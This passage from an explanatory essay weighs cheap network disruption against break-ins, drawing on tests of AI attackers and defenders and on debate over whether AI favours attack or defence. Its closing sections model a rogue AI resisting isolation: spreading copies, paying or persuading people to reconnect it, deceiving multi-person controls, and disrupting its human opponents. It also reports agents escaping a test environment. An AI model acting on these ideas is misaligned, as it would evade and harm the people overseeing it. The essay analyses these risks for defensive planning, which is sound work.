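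| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Real break-ins would probably be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The $50 excludes the attacker's time and any servers used to hide where the attack came from.

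Some attempts cost less than a €10 flood. The Decoder reports that an attempt on one of AISI's test networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap attempt by a weak model may well fail.

An average price for a break-in would mean little, because targets differ so much. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) helped collect estimates of what offensive operations cost. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), he notes that they varied by six orders of magnitude, the same ratio as between $1,000 and $1 billion.

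### The price of an hour

Disruption looks much more expensive if the attacker wants it to last. If €10 buys a flood that takes the target offline for ten minutes, keeping it offline for 14 days (336 hours) at that rate of €60 an hour would cost about €20,000.

The median intruder in Mandiant's investigations also had access for 14 days before being discovered. If the break-in had cost $168, as in AISI's test, each hour of access would have cost 50 cents. At one dollar to the euro, the flood's hourly price was 120 times as high.

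This comparison favors the intruder. Mandiant investigates successful break-ins, so its figures leave out the cost of failed attempts, and an hour of secret access isn't equivalent to an hour of outage. The effects of a flood can also outlast its traffic. If ten minutes of flooding caused two hours of trouble, the hourly price would fall to €5. But if the target were well protected, the customer might pay and get no outage.

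A ship's captain can cut an undersea cable with very little effort by dragging an anchor, and the cable may be out of service for months. But users whose traffic can take another route are perhaps inconvenienced for only a day.

### How long the effect lasts

A flood or a hijack generally works only while the attacker keeps it going and nobody blocks it. Intruders can stay much longer. In 2025 the median stay was 122 days, both for spies and for North Koreans who had got hired as IT workers. One backdoor, BRICKSTORM, remained on routers and similar equipment for nearly 400 days. Kutscher points out that many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so they can no longer tell how such an intruder got in.

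An intruder who wants an outage can also cause a worse one than an outsider could. Ransomware groups have begun to attack the systems that victims need for recovery, including backups and the software that runs virtual machines. The victim then has to pay the ransom or rebuild. An outsider could make a company unreachable for an afternoon, but its files and backups would still be intact.

An attacker who controls a network can also disrupt it, which matters more as break-ins get cheaper. If taking over a network costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker has less reason to settle for flooding it.

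No published study has tested both kinds of attacker against the same targets and compared how often they got a lasting result. The judgement that control lasts longer comes from comparing known incidents, which exclude most failed attempts. It is probably still right, because the difference is so large, with disruption lasting hours and control lasting months.

### What disruption has in its favour

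A company that learns of a software flaw can fix it, often within days. But a public website has to accept requests from strangers, so an attacker can flood it without discovering anything secret, and the company can only add capacity and filters.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a network also faces fewer obstacles than one who wants to break in. Lohn gives the example of an intruder who has to get through a firewall, install a program without alerting the antivirus software, and then send data out without looking unusual. A mistake at any of these steps can end the attack. Someone flooding the same company with traffic doesn't have to hide it, only send more than the company and those protecting it can handle.

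An attacker can avoid a strong target by attacking one of its suppliers instead, as in the attack on Dyn. Lohn thinks AI might make shared weaknesses more common. If a few AI systems write most of the world's software, or defend most of its networks, they may repeat the same mistake in thousands of places. He adds that this isn't inevitable, because developers could instruct the systems to vary their work.

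Physical damage has the advantage that a software update cannot repair it. Someone has to bring the right parts to the broken equipment, which took months in the Red Sea.

Disruption is especially easy for an attacker who doesn't care which system fails. Lohn imagines someone attacking the police station, a dam, the electric grid and the fire department at once to cause havoc in one area. If each attack has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%, while the chance that all four succeed is 0.2⁴ = 0.16%.

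### Why the biggest outages are poor evidence

The failures at Facebook, AWS and Cloudflare are the most striking outages in the table, but all three began inside the companies, and an outsider would have had to break in to cause them. Most of the attacks and accidents that began outside the victim's network did less damage, because filters or spare routes limited their effects. The attack on Dyn is the clearest exception.

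AI is likely to narrow disruption's advantage further, unless defenders use it to make break-ins harder just as quickly. A €10 attack that needs no skill can't become much cheaper or simpler, but AI could greatly reduce the time and skill needed for a break-in that once took an expert weeks.

### Tests of AI defenders

Boboila and colleagues built a defender that combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules respond immediately to familiar signs of an intrusion, and the model looks for patterns across many machines over time. They tried it against seven kinds of attack on two test networks of real machines, including industrial equipment.

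In one attack, the warning signs were too faint and irregular for the rules, which protected none of the five assets that mattered. With the language model added, the defender protected all five. In another attack, the intruder kept returning with a stolen login. The rules ended each session but never blocked the login, while the model detected the pattern and blocked the login.

The defender could also cause some of the disruption an attacker wants. Disconnecting a suspicious machine stops both intruders and staff from using it. Boboila and colleagues therefore counted the disruption caused by the defender in the score. They did not test attackers who study the defender and change tactics, or attackers who target the defender itself.

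*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, imitating one of five state-backed hacking groups, and the defender had 30 minutes to prepare. The attacker took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten contests on a company network, but it won none of the ten on a military network, which ended with either a win for the defender or no winner.

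The military network's layout may have protected it more than the defender did. In earlier tests, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over a military network of this kind, and 4 hours for a company network. The attackers in the new contests had about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues think more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans.

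In eight of the ten contests on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing the machines and sent its own commands through it. An AI defender with wide powers is worth capturing. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns designers about this danger and advises them not to put so much control in one place unless the benefits and the security justify it.

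Both experiments concern intruders, and neither measured how an AI defender copes with a flood, a hijack or a cut cable. The BlueSTAR design does allow for losing contact with its language model, which runs behind an API. If the API becomes unreachable, the fixed rules keep running, but the defender can no longer reason about unfamiliar attacks.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. He then asked how AI would affect each and found no single answer.

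Defenders get some of their advantages from owning the network. They decide what connects to what, can run large AI models on their own computers, and can unplug a machine. An intruder has to run a model on the victim's computers or send data to a distant one, and either may give the attack away. Attackers' advantages include choosing the target and the moment, and needing to succeed only once.

Whether an expert AI attacker beats an expert AI defender depends largely on how many flaws remain to be found. Lohn cites the common view that the best attackers can get into anything with enough time, which would mean that the attacker often wins. But if AI defenders find and fix most flaws first, or write software that they can prove secure, even a superhuman attacker might find no way in.

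Others have made firmer predictions. The Washington think tank CNAS argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI had so far helped defenders but might come to favour attackers. An article in Lawfare, using evidence up to early 2025, argued instead that AI makes the least difference when state-backed hackers attack large, well-funded organisations. By December 2025, Lohn sounded more worried. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his argument that AI-assisted hacking threatens the practice of protecting a system with several layers of defence.

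His concern followed a real case, a spying campaign against about 30 targets, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80–90% of the work. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into its systems over a weekend. But Kutscher found that the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

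The latest results favour attackers more than earlier ones did. In response to the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told all organisations that their risks had changed, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But the test had no active defender, so it can't show which side would win if both had AI. Some targets are also still too hard for these models. When the security company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest, "elite" ones, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

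### Disrupting an AI that defends itself well

If a rogue AI were better than people at finding and fixing security flaws, breaking into its systems might become nearly impossible, but its cables and power lines would be no stronger than before. However clever it was, it couldn't send 10 gigabits per second down a link that carries 1, or repair a broken undersea cable without a ship and a crew. This is the best reason to think that disruption would become more useful, relative to taking control, against a highly capable AI. The limits on links are well established, but the claim that a future AI would have fixed almost every flaw is an assumption.

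People who expect such an AI to adapt can reply that it would prepare before anyone cut the links. It could spread its copies, store what they need and arrange several connections for each site. Lohn expects some AI systems to need few outside connections or none, since the model already contains much of the information they would otherwise fetch. Opponents of such a system would have fewer connections to cut. The AI might also persuade or pay someone to reconnect it. Companies already prepare for failures in some of these ways, but nobody has seen an AI do so against determined human opponents.

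An attacker who has to cut every link may also well fail, even if each cut is likely to succeed. If each of eight sites has one connection, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of cutting each one, the chance of cutting all eight is 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%. With two separate connections at each site, it falls to 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19%. A government with legal authority over all the network operators might do much better, because a single order could reach them all.

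Disruption and hardening could help each other. Some RAND researchers think people can build safeguards that would hold against any AI, however intelligent, including encryption, bandwidth limits, equipment with no network connection, and rules that require several people to act together to bypass a control. A critic could answer that humans have already beaten some of these measures, as when the Stuxnet worm got into Iranian nuclear equipment that wasn't connected to the internet. Requiring several people to agree looks more promising, but an AI might deceive them all with the same false story. Neither side can test its view on a superhuman AI today.

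### People depend on the same networks

An AI under attack could disrupt its human opponents in return. They need networks to communicate, pay suppliers and order spare parts, and many no longer practise doing these things any other way. Facebook's engineers lost their messaging system, and some of their door badges stopped working, in the failure they were trying to repair. A government searching for copies of an AI would have a similar problem on a much larger scale.

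People trying to isolate the AI have to find and cut nearly every useful link, whereas the AI may only need to cause enough trouble to slow them down. Lohn writes that AI may help "to attempt many disruptions" when any one of them would be enough. The AI could also choose targets it doesn't depend on, such as a payment system or the phones used by repair crews.

Unlike an AI, people can meet in a room, carry messages by car and operate many machines by hand, and they run the power stations. But Lohn warns that people can lose these advantages as companies automate. A self-driving car without a steering wheel has no manual mode, and workers who never use manual controls forget how to. He recommends keeping such controls, practising for emergencies caused by AI, and requiring a delay or human approval before a computer can do something dangerous. These measures would also help against human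 attackers, so the case for them doesn't depend on a rogue AI appearing.

A long disruption would also hurt the AI. Its data centres need electricity, and the people who supply the fuel and repair the grid use the same networks as everyone else. An AI with its own power supply and plenty of stored work might outlast a society that couldn't process payments for a week. Over several months, it would probably run short of working parts and power unless it had robots that could replace the people it had cut off.
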